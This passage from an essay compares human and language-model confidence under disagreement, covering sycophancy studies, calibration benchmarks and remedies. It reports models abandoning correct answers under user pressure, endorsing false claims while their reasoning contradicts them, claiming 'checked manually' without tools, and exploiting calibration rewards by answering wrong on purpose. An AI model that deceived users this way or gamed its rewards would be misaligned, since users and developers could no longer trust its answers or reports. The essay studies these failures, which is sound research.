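These rewards are a problem for anyone who treats an opponent's firmness as evidence. In the earlier example, advisers who claimed to be certain were right 88% of the time. Suppose half of them start claiming certainty on every question to win clients. Out of 100 answers, the 50 from honest advisers will include 15 correct and 2 mistaken claims of certainty. The other 50 will all sound certain, and 30 will be correct. Now only 45 of the 67 claims of certainty are correct, or 67%. If every adviser does the same, the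 figure falls to 60%, and a listener learns nothing from how sure anyone sounds.

This affects both sides of the philosophical dispute. Elga lets a person consider how confident an opponent seemed when deciding how likely each of them is to be right. But where people are trusted more for being firm, the person should give the opponent's confidence very little weight. The person should also be careful about counting confident supporters, because colleagues who all sound sure may have picked up their confidence from one another.

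An adviser who has done well by standing her ground has reason to doubt her own confidence. If wanting status makes people sincerely overrate themselves, she may feel surer than her record justifies without meaning to bluff. A steadfast norm may still permit her to keep a well-supported credence of 0.7, but it doesn't permit her to present it as certainty. She can defend her answer while saying that she expects to be wrong three times in ten, though a rival who claims to be certain may be more persuasive.

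### Publishing the record

A public track record makes that kind of bluffing riskier. Results from Sah and colleagues suggest that the record should appear beside the advice, because people may not look for it when an adviser sounds sure. It should also be easy to read. Few clients will compare dozens of stated probabilities with what happened, but a score can summarize the comparison.

Suppose two advisers give the same answers and are right 70% of the time, but one always claims to be 70% sure and the other 95% sure. On the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the adviser who claims 70% averages 0.21 and the other averages 0.27. An adviser who cares about her long-run score therefore does best by stating her real confidence.

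A short record can have the opposite effect. On a single question, the adviser who says 95% outscores her honest colleague whenever the answer is right, which is 70% of the time. Over ten independent questions, she needs at least nine right answers to outscore him, which happens about 15% of the time. Over a hundred, her chance is well below 1%. A ranking published after a handful of questions will therefore often place the exaggerator first.

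Scores can also protect honest advisers from clients who overreact to mistakes. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form opinions of advisers quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. A well-calibrated adviser who says she is 70% sure will still be wrong three times in ten, and clients who remember only the misses may leave. Under the Brier score, her penalty for each miss is 0.49, compared with 0.90 for a colleague who said 95%.

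Published records probably won't stop people from copying a confident colleague, since Cheng's participants did so even when they could see the true rank. Records may not make people take enough advice either, since Soll and Mannes's participants had feedback on accuracy and still favoured their own estimates. But the same study suggests a simple remedy when two colleagues disagree about a number: they can give both estimates to a third person to combine.

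## How language models keep and abandon their answers

When a user objects to a language model's answer, the model's reply is a poor guide to which of them is right. The same model can keep a wrong answer and abandon a correct one, and which error it makes depends partly on whether the user suggests a different answer.

### Reading a model's confidence

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. If a question allows only the answers "a" and "b", researchers can treat the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. Companies often keep these probabilities private, so many researchers ask the model how likely its answer is to be right.

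A model's stated confidence can differ from the confidence implied by its output probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that output probabilities tracked whether answers were correct, while stated confidence tracked how ready a model was to commit to an answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) followed both measures through conversations with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the user asked the model to answer again, its stated confidence fell and its output probabilities often rose, although its accuracy stayed the same. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a conversation made a model less confident just because they measured confidence differently.

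### Calibration in 2026

*ConfidenceBench*, published by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues in July 2026, tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. These included physical puzzles, calculations and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Someone who guesses among the four options and always says 25% gets a Brier score of about 0.19, where lower is better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person's score is weak evidence about people in general.

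The Brier score also rewards resolution, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven older models, most from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their accuracy averaged 79%. Like people, they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

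Dorst showed that this hard-easy effect can arise when researchers use the results to decide which questions were hard. One of the tests that Michael and colleagues used avoids this problem. The prompt gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model outputs a guess at the person's age at death and a probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability, and the question itself shows how hard it is. When the guess had to be within one year, confidence averaged 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%.

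For every 10-point fall in the best achievable chance of success, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in ordinary chat models and by less than 2 points in models marketed as reasoning models.

### An adviser who didn't exist

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied how models respond to advice. Each trial had four steps:

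1. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers took its confidence from its output probabilities.
2. They asked again, and either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".
3. They also told it about another model, supposedly right between 50% and 100% of the time on such questions, which had agreed, disagreed or given an answer that was hidden. The researchers had invented this adviser.
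4. The model gave its final answer, and they measured its confidence in its original choice.

People remember what they said a moment ago, but a language model in this kind of test has only the text it is given, so the researchers could erase its first answer completely.

Most of the tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With the first answer visible, it changed its answer only when the adviser disagreed. When the first answer was visible and the model received no advice, its confidence was 21 percentage points higher than Bayes' rule would justify.

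The model did more than copy its first answer. In one easy task, it had to choose which of two numbers was even. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. In the latitude task, the bias disappeared when they told the model that the first answer came from a different model. Soll and Mannes found that people also treat an estimate differently when it is their own.

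The model also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far, on average, as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall by 17 points, to about 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it at about 37%, and the model would switch to the adviser's answer.

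As with the claim held at 0.9, the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The table compares that rule with what Gemma 3 12B did when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

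An adviser that was right half the time, no better than a coin flip, reversed most answers held with confidence below about 0.77. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because a model doesn't always make the same choice when it answers a question again. The averages that Kumaran and colleagues report imply that about 12% of answers changed when there was no advice.

In an ordinary chat, the model's earlier answer stays visible, so the two biases work against each other. Opposing advice reversed 85.0% of Gemma 3 12B's answers when the earlier answer was hidden, but only 39.2% when it was visible. The model's final confidence in its first choice was 30 points too low when that choice was hidden and about 9 points too high when it was visible.

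Other models had similar biases. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed the larger Gemma 3 27B's confidence 3.4 times as much as it should have, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4o 2.4 times as much. Opposing advice reversed GPT-4o's answers almost as often when it could see them (83.8%) as when it couldn't (87.9%). OpenAI's o1-preview also kept its answer more often when it could see it, but the researchers had no access to its output probabilities. A small DeepSeek model did the task about as well as the others but couldn't follow the advice. All these models are now old, and the 0.77 threshold comes only from Gemma 3 12B.

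### Forecasts that barely respond to news

Models can also react too little. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) paired 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with news stories, for 1,613 pairs in all. They had small open models make a forecast before and after seeing each story, then compared the change with how the average Metaculus forecast had moved.

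The models often changed their forecasts too little or in the wrong direction. Even the best model matched the crowd's direction (up, down or roughly unchanged) only 35% of the time. When the researchers asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best result was about 49%, so part of the difficulty was turning a correct reading of the news into a new probability. Giving the models every story since the question opened didn't help, and made the two larger ones worse.

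The crowd is an imperfect standard, because forecasters may have been reacting to something other than the story the researchers found. The models also stated their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a change of a few percentage points, but the results were much the same when the researchers used output probabilities. Nobody has repeated the test in the same form on large current models, so it's unclear whether they have the same weakness.

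The same difference may explain why Gemma overreacted to advice and these models underreacted to news. The adviser gave Gemma an answer it could adopt, whereas the models reading a news story had to work out for themselves what the forecast should be.

### Objecting and supplying an answer

Tran's experiments support this explanation. They separate the effect of asking again or objecting from the effect of any answer the user supplies. In several small open models, users who stated the correct answer got at least four times as many errors fixed as users who asked again or agreed with the model. When users stated a plausible wrong answer, the models abandoned many correct ones. A bare "I think that's wrong" led the models to change correct answers but rarely to fix wrong ones.

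Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 answers that were still wrong after it was asked once to answer again. Further requests fixed two of them and starting a new chat fixed none, but supplying the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. The model usually copied the user's words exactly, so a user can't assume that a model has checked a correction it accepts.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models change their answers less often when questioned than when given a rival claim. Asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, depending on the model, while explicit false claims changed between 15% and 34%. Some of the models were older, such as OpenAI's o3.

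Users sometimes have good reasons for objecting, so a test that counts every changed answer as a failure would reward stubbornness. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured justified and unjustified changes separately in four small open models. The models abandoned 17% to 74% of their correct answers when a user suggested a wrong answer without giving reasons, and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when they received a reference note supporting the correct one.

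The same note fixed fewer errors, only 40% to 56%, when it appeared as the user's own opinion. These models gave way to unsupported claims but trusted good evidence less when a user vouched for it, so they evidently didn't just defer to users.

### What a bare objection is worth

Even an objection without reasons can be evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, they will object to 12 wrong ones and 8 right ones. An objection therefore lowers the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 40%, and the model should take it seriously. In many experiments, however, researchers object to right answers as readily as to wrong ones, so the objection carries no information, but the model has no way to detect this.

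In either case, the sensible response is to check the work again. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, found that a bare complaint instead lowered models' confidence in correct and incorrect work equally. Bui, a Google researcher, tested five of the company's Gemini models, including the recent Gemini 4.0 Argon. The table shows how often mistaken criticism made each model spoil correct work.

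| Model | Difficult exam questions | Professional reports | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70.2% | 93.3% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.2% | 100% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 35.0% | 53.3% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.0% | 26.7% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 7.5% | 0% | 8.9% |

The newest model was the most resistant on all three tasks, although the reports test had only 20 scenarios. On a second coding test, however, Gemini 4.0 Argon spoiled 10.4% of correct work, slightly more than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's 8.6%. A model can also avoid spoiling correct work by ignoring all criticism, so the table alone doesn't prove that newer models judge criticism better. On the exam questions, accuracy after feedback was 27.6% for the weakest model and 68.1% for Gemini 4.0 Argon, but some of that difference may come from better first answers.

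### Users who keep insisting

Many studies stop after one objection, but real users may persist. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who sent five messages to each of eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. For example, the user might be a team leader who insists that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should hold its position if the team leader only gets more upset, but change it if the team leader shares a message in which the colleague admits it.

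On average, the models gave way to pressure without new reasons in 33% of the conversations designed to test sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of accuracy. The rate ranged from 14% to 46% across models. No model broke the rule about revising its position when new evidence called for it. Pulipaka and colleagues take this mainly as confirmation that the scoring doesn't penalise justified changes, not as proof that the models update well. The models probably give way less often in everyday use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that a DeepSeek model had failed.

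Longer conversations produced much higher rates. In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues had a simulated user defend a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, for up to 25 turns. The table shows the share of 100 such beliefs that each commercial model had endorsed by turn 5 and by turn 25.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
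| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model did not give the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the conversations, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts.

The simulated user had to offer a new argument every time, but nearly all the tactics available to it were recognised fallacies. Even two dozen such arguments from one person, taken together, gave the models no reason to change their answers.

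Some of the models write out their reasoning before they reply. In 50% to 89% of the replies that Tang and colleagues analysed, the reasoning still contained the correct position when the model gave way. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply didn't contain one. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model produced its answer. Still, this seems different from what conciliatory philosophers recommend, since the models endorsed claims that their reasoning still contradicted.

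### How far people and models differ

Kumaran and colleagues point out that people also favour a choice they have already made. In one experiment, people first judged which of two general directions some dots were moving in, and then estimated the exact direction. Their first judgement strongly biased the estimate. People and models seem to differ more in how they treat disagreement, because people usually give advice too little weight, while the models in this study gave opposing advice too much.

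One possible reason is that companies train models partly on human ratings, which may reward deference. But if deference were the whole explanation, the models should also have overreacted to agreement, and Gemma 3 12B hardly did. Kumaran and colleagues therefore think the models are oversensitive to contradiction in particular.

The contrast with people is less certain than it looks. Most advice experiments measure how far a person's numerical estimate moves, but this one measured how far the models' confidence in one of two options moved. Someone who moves their estimate of a date only a quarter of the way towards an adviser's may still have lost a lot of confidence in their original estimate. The models were also told exactly how accurate the adviser was supposed to be, whereas people usually have to guess.

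The figure of 2.58 also comes from trials in which the model wasn't shown its first answer, whereas people can't choose to forget theirs. When the answer was visible, Gemma 3 12B was slightly overconfident after opposing advice, which is closer to how people behave. GPT-4o was underconfident by 25 points, so it differs more clearly from people.

Tests in which models face persistent users are even harder to compare with the human experiments, where participants typically see a stranger's estimate once and nobody argues with them. It would be fairer to give people and current models the same two-option questions and the same adviser, keep their first answers visible, and ask both how confident they are before and after the advice.

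## Which human remedies work for language models

Researchers have tried most of the remedies for human overconfidence on language models. Some work better on models than on people, because a model can answer thousands of scored questions and can start a new conversation without remembering the last one. Others depend on conditions that models rarely meet, such as advisers who make different mistakes.

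### Recalibration

People can correct their confidence if they have a long record on similar questions, but few have one. Such a record is easy to build for a model. Kumaran and colleagues used 40,000 questions about the latitudes of cities to correct the confidence of Gemma 3 12B.

Their method, temperature scaling, is the standard one. A model gives each possible answer a raw score, and temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, the temperature τ, before the scores are converted into probabilities. The probability of an answer with score *z* is exp(*z*/τ) divided by the sum of that quantity over all possible answers.

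When there are two possible answers, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. Researchers choose the temperature that brings confidence closest to accuracy on a set of test questions. For Gemma 3 12B, that temperature was 3.3, which turns 99% into about 80%.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) points out that temperature scaling can't improve resolution, because it keeps answers in the same order of confidence. An answer that was at 90% before scaling still ranks above one that was at 80%.

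The right temperature also depends on the questions. Suppose 75% of a model's 90% answers on a trivia test are right, so researchers fit a temperature of 2, which lowers 90% to 75%. If they use the same temperature on arithmetic, where 95% of the model's 90% answers are right, its underconfidence grows from 5 points to 20. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, say that a temperature fitted on one subject often fails on another, and propose changing the model itself during training instead. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a different correction based on output probabilities did worse than no correction when the researchers moved it from one set of maths problems to another, though a second version of their method did better.

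Pushback causes the same problem within a single subject. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B trivia questions and then sent it persuasive messages. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy (the calibration error) rose from 6 points to 26, and was still 26 points with a standard correction similar to temperature scaling. One likely reason is that a model can give a high probability to a wrong answer it has just taken from the user, so 90% confidence no longer corresponds to the same accuracy as before.

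As with Roush's two diners, the solution is to keep a separate record for disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained a small additional program to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity, using the model's accuracy at each stage of the conversation. With this program, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 5 points for first answers and 2 after persuasion. The program worked nearly as well on two other sets of questions, but it requires access to the model's internal activity.

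### Asking again without the conversation

Police should record a witness's confidence immediately because nobody can recover it later. With a model, someone can ask the original question again in a new conversation, where no user has objected.

Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this by measuring Llama's confidence in each reply when it saw only the original question and that reply, without the persuasion in between. The calibration error stayed between 7 and 9 points over five turns. For Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed between 20 and 25 points because the model was badly overconfident from the start. A fresh context removes the influence of the conversation but not the mistakes a model would make anyway, which is why new chats fixed none of the 81 persistent errors in Tran's experiment.

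Telling a model to ignore information works less well, as it does with jurors. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing about dishes, and told them which side was the user's. Both models favoured the user on average. Telling them to ignore the user's identity left much of this bias in place, and telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side.

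The researchers then showed each model the verdict of a fresh copy that saw the parties labelled only with random letters. This reduced the bias much more. But some bias remained, as GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't.

A model can also write down its confidence before it reads any criticism. Bui had five Gemini models respond to criticism of 20 draft reports and calculations, 15 of them sound. Under ordinary conditions, mistaken criticism led the models to spoil 55% of the sound drafts. When they first recorded their main claims, evidence and confidence, and had a rule for using that record, they spoiled only 12%. They still fixed the flawed drafts after valid criticism in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 24 without the record. When the models wrote the same record after reading the criticism, they still spoiled 45%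 of the sound drafts.

An early record can also preserve a bad guess. In a financial test, smaller Gemini models often started with a wrong calculation, and keeping it despite a helpful hint lowered their accuracy. The record is most useful when the model has already run a test or checked a source.

### Training on scored probabilities

Quick, clear feedback helped weather forecasters become well calibrated. Developers can give a language model similar feedback by training it on thousands of scored answers, but a complaint in a chat doesn't permanently change the model.

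In ordinary training for reasoning, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, so a lucky guess scores as well as knowledge. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model output its confidence with each answer and subtracted its Brier score from its reward. If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and it outputs 70%, its average reward is 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. If it outputs 95%, the average falls to 0.7 − 0.27 = 0.43.

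Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, many of which lacked some of the information needed to answer them. On similar questions, the calibration error was 37 points after ordinary training and 3 after the new training, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other tests, the error averaged 40 points before either kind of training, 46 after ordinary training and 21 after the new training. The benefit carried over only partly to new tasks, as it does in people.

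*CALIBER* (2026) trained models on maths problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The training also improved calibration on separate science and trivia tests.

A poorly designed calibration reward can encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. If a model earned only the negative of its Brier score, an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right would average −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer given with almost no confidence would do better, scoring close to 0. Adding a point for each right answer removes this incentive, but quadrupling the Brier penalty restores it, because the honest answer then averages 0.7 − 0.84 = −0.14. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this problem and found that models do exploit unsafe ones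 in practice.

These rewards apply to single answers. Since Llama was fairly well calibrated on its first answers but badly calibrated after persuasion, developers probably need to score replies to objections as well.

### Looking for reasons against an answer

Considering the opposite helps people because it makes them look for evidence they would otherwise overlook. A model can produce reasons against almost anything on request, so it may become less confident whether or not it has found a real problem.

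Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models from late 2025 to review attempted solutions to 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex gave its own solutions an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. Telling the models to look for bugs before they answered reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. Sometimes the search found a real fault. An ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix that failed an 85% chance of being correct, while a reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that a later step would still leave out the new information.

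When told to look for bugs, GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its confidence by 11 points on good solutions and 12 on bad ones, so the instruction made it more cautious without helping it tell them apart. Simple recalibration worked better, leaving a calibration error of 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug-finding instruction. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their confidence more on bad solutions, as they should, but with only 100 tasks this could have been chance.

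A model can also become less confident without such an instruction. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates while the work was in progress, Claude's average confidence fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point. It fell by similar amounts on tasks where Claude succeeded and tasks where it failed.

A more disciplined method is to ask about rival answers separately and check whether their probabilities total more than 100%. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that has little information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. Asked separately about two birth years, it gives 60% confidence to 1980 and 60% to 1990. Dividing each figure by the total of 120% gives 50%. If the model also gave 60% to three other years, each would fall to 20%. The method lowers confidence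 most when a model gives high confidence to every answer, and hardly at all when it gives the alternatives low confidence. Combined with a measure of how often the model repeats its answer, the method improved calibration on two sets of factual questions.

Searching for new evidence may help models more than thinking longer. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. A system that searched for relevant evidence was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for reasoning models.

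### Telling an argument from insistence

Good forecasters revise their forecasts according to how strong the new evidence is. To do the same in a conversation, a model has to respond differently to a new argument than to a repeated objection.

Whether a bare objection helps depends partly on how much the model can write to check its answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens (words or parts of words) in reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. This may partly explain why Tran's models, which users often asked to answer briefly, rarely corrected themselves after an objection.

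Lee gives a rule for when objecting to every answer helps. A model that corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones becomes more accurate only if its initial accuracy was below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B, this threshold is 0.43/(0.43 + 0.14), or about 76%, and the model started at 66%. A model with the same rates that started at 90% would lose about 8 points.

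It is hard to make a model resist mistaken objections without making it resist valid ones too. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it from abandoning right answers, the model also almost stopped correcting wrong ones. As Bui told Gemini models more firmly to stand by their answers, they rejected more hints, both mistaken and valid. Recording confidence first worked better. For four Gemini models, it raised the average of two rates, how often they resisted mistaken hints and how often they accepted valid ones, by about 6 to 7 points.

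More careful instructions can also help. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a prompt that told models to hold their position under pressure, draw proportionate conclusions and stay warm towards the user. The prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophantic failures from 27% to 8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 25%.

Training can partly teach models when to hold a position and when to accept a correction. Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2025) that models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting good corrections, and that models trained only to accept it had the opposite problem. Training on both kinds of conversation gave the best overall results. The experiment would be worth repeating with current models and users who persist for 25 turns.

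### Many copies, one mistake

Averaging people's estimates works because their errors partly cancel. Copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging a hundred of their answers removes little besides random variation.

Suppose a model's estimates of historical dates are typically off by 30 years, combining a 24-year error that every copy shares with an 18-year error that varies randomly between copies (the squares add up, so 24² + 18² = 30²). Averaging the estimates of 100 copies would leave a typical error of about 24 years. Averaging the estimates of 100 people with independent errors of the same overall size would reduce it to 3 years.

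Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that their method of checking rival answers was better calibrated with 10 requests to a model than repeated sampling was with 100. Repeated answers can still improve accuracy, as Damani and colleagues showed by giving more weight to those in which their trained model was more confident.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent judgments. On 87% of tasks, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed, before any work began, about whether an attempt would succeed. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right, and nearly all of them were too optimistic. When told to look for problems, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right. It therefore helps to check how often two models make the same mistakes before using one for a second opinion on the other.

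### When nobody checks the record

A public record can discourage human advisers from bluffing only if other people check it. Users of language models may trust an answer for the wrong reasons. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

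Developers' own tests often reward bluffing too. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Tan and colleagues describe a proposal by Adam Kalai and colleagues to penalize wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

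Training can also reward a model for agreeing with the user. Programs called reward models often score answers during training in place of human raters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on cases where they had preferred the right answer. When a user suggested a wrong answer, they switched to it in 12% to 87% of these cases, depending on the reward model and the test. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), rewarding a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers seemed to make its calibration worse, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

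A model that disagrees with a user also needs to say so clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when models correct a user's false claim, they tend to do it indirectly and mix in some agreement. In a study of 300 people, these ambiguous replies sometimes failed to correct the misconception.

Reputation can't act as a check on overconfidence in models, as it sometimes does in human advisers, unless somebody publishes scores that penalise misplaced confidence. Tests such as ConfidenceBench provide such scores, but they help only users who see them.

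### Does a model know itself better than its user does?

Lackey's defence of holding firm relies on people knowing things about their own state that their opponents don't. The evidence suggests that a model's statements about its own state, such as that it is sure or that the user hasn't influenced it, are much less reliable than a diner's knowledge that she is sober.

In Tran's conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence and output probabilities diverged, and two other signs of confidence often moved differently from both: the model's judgement of whether its own answer was true, and a measure based on its internal activity. The internal measure rose both when the model switched to a right answer and when it kept a wrong one. Such a model may therefore have no single inner confidence to report.

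Models are also poor at answering as they would have without a piece of information. Christian and Mazor asked them to decide cases such as loan applications as if they didn't know the applicant's race and gender. This instruction moved their answers further from those of copies that hadn't been given the race and gender.

Facts about what a model has done are more useful, because other people can check them. A log can show whether it ran the tests or opened the file. Bui found that asking models to note their evidence helped when the notes referred to a real check, such as a test run. On exam questions where the models had no tools, they often wrote "checked manually", and asking for the notes slightly lowered their accuracy. A model therefore has better grounds for holding firm when it can point to a passed test than when it says it feels sure.

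| Remedy | Evidence in people | Condition for transfer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Corrects confidence on familiar kinds of question | A record from the same subject and the same stage of the conversation | Transfers in part |
| Recording confidence early | A witness's first statement is more informative than later ones | A fresh context, or a record made before the objection | Transfers |
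| Scored feedback | Helps forecasters, with limited benefit on new tasks | A reward that never favours a deliberate mistake | Transfers for single answers; largely untested after pushback |
| Considering the opposite | Reduces bias, especially with good counter-arguments | A search that finds real faults, not just more doubt | Transfers in part |
| Revising in proportion to evidence | Accurate forecasters revise often, usually by a little | Training or instructions that also reward accepting good corrections | Transfers in part |
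| Averaging judgements | Cancels errors that differ between people | Models that make different mistakes | Transfers in part; copies of one model add little |
| Reputation and exposure | Can penalise overconfidence when people see the results | Published scores that users actually see | Fails without them |
| Personal information | Most reliable when others can check it | A log of what the model has done | Transfers in part; statements of certainty are weak evidence |
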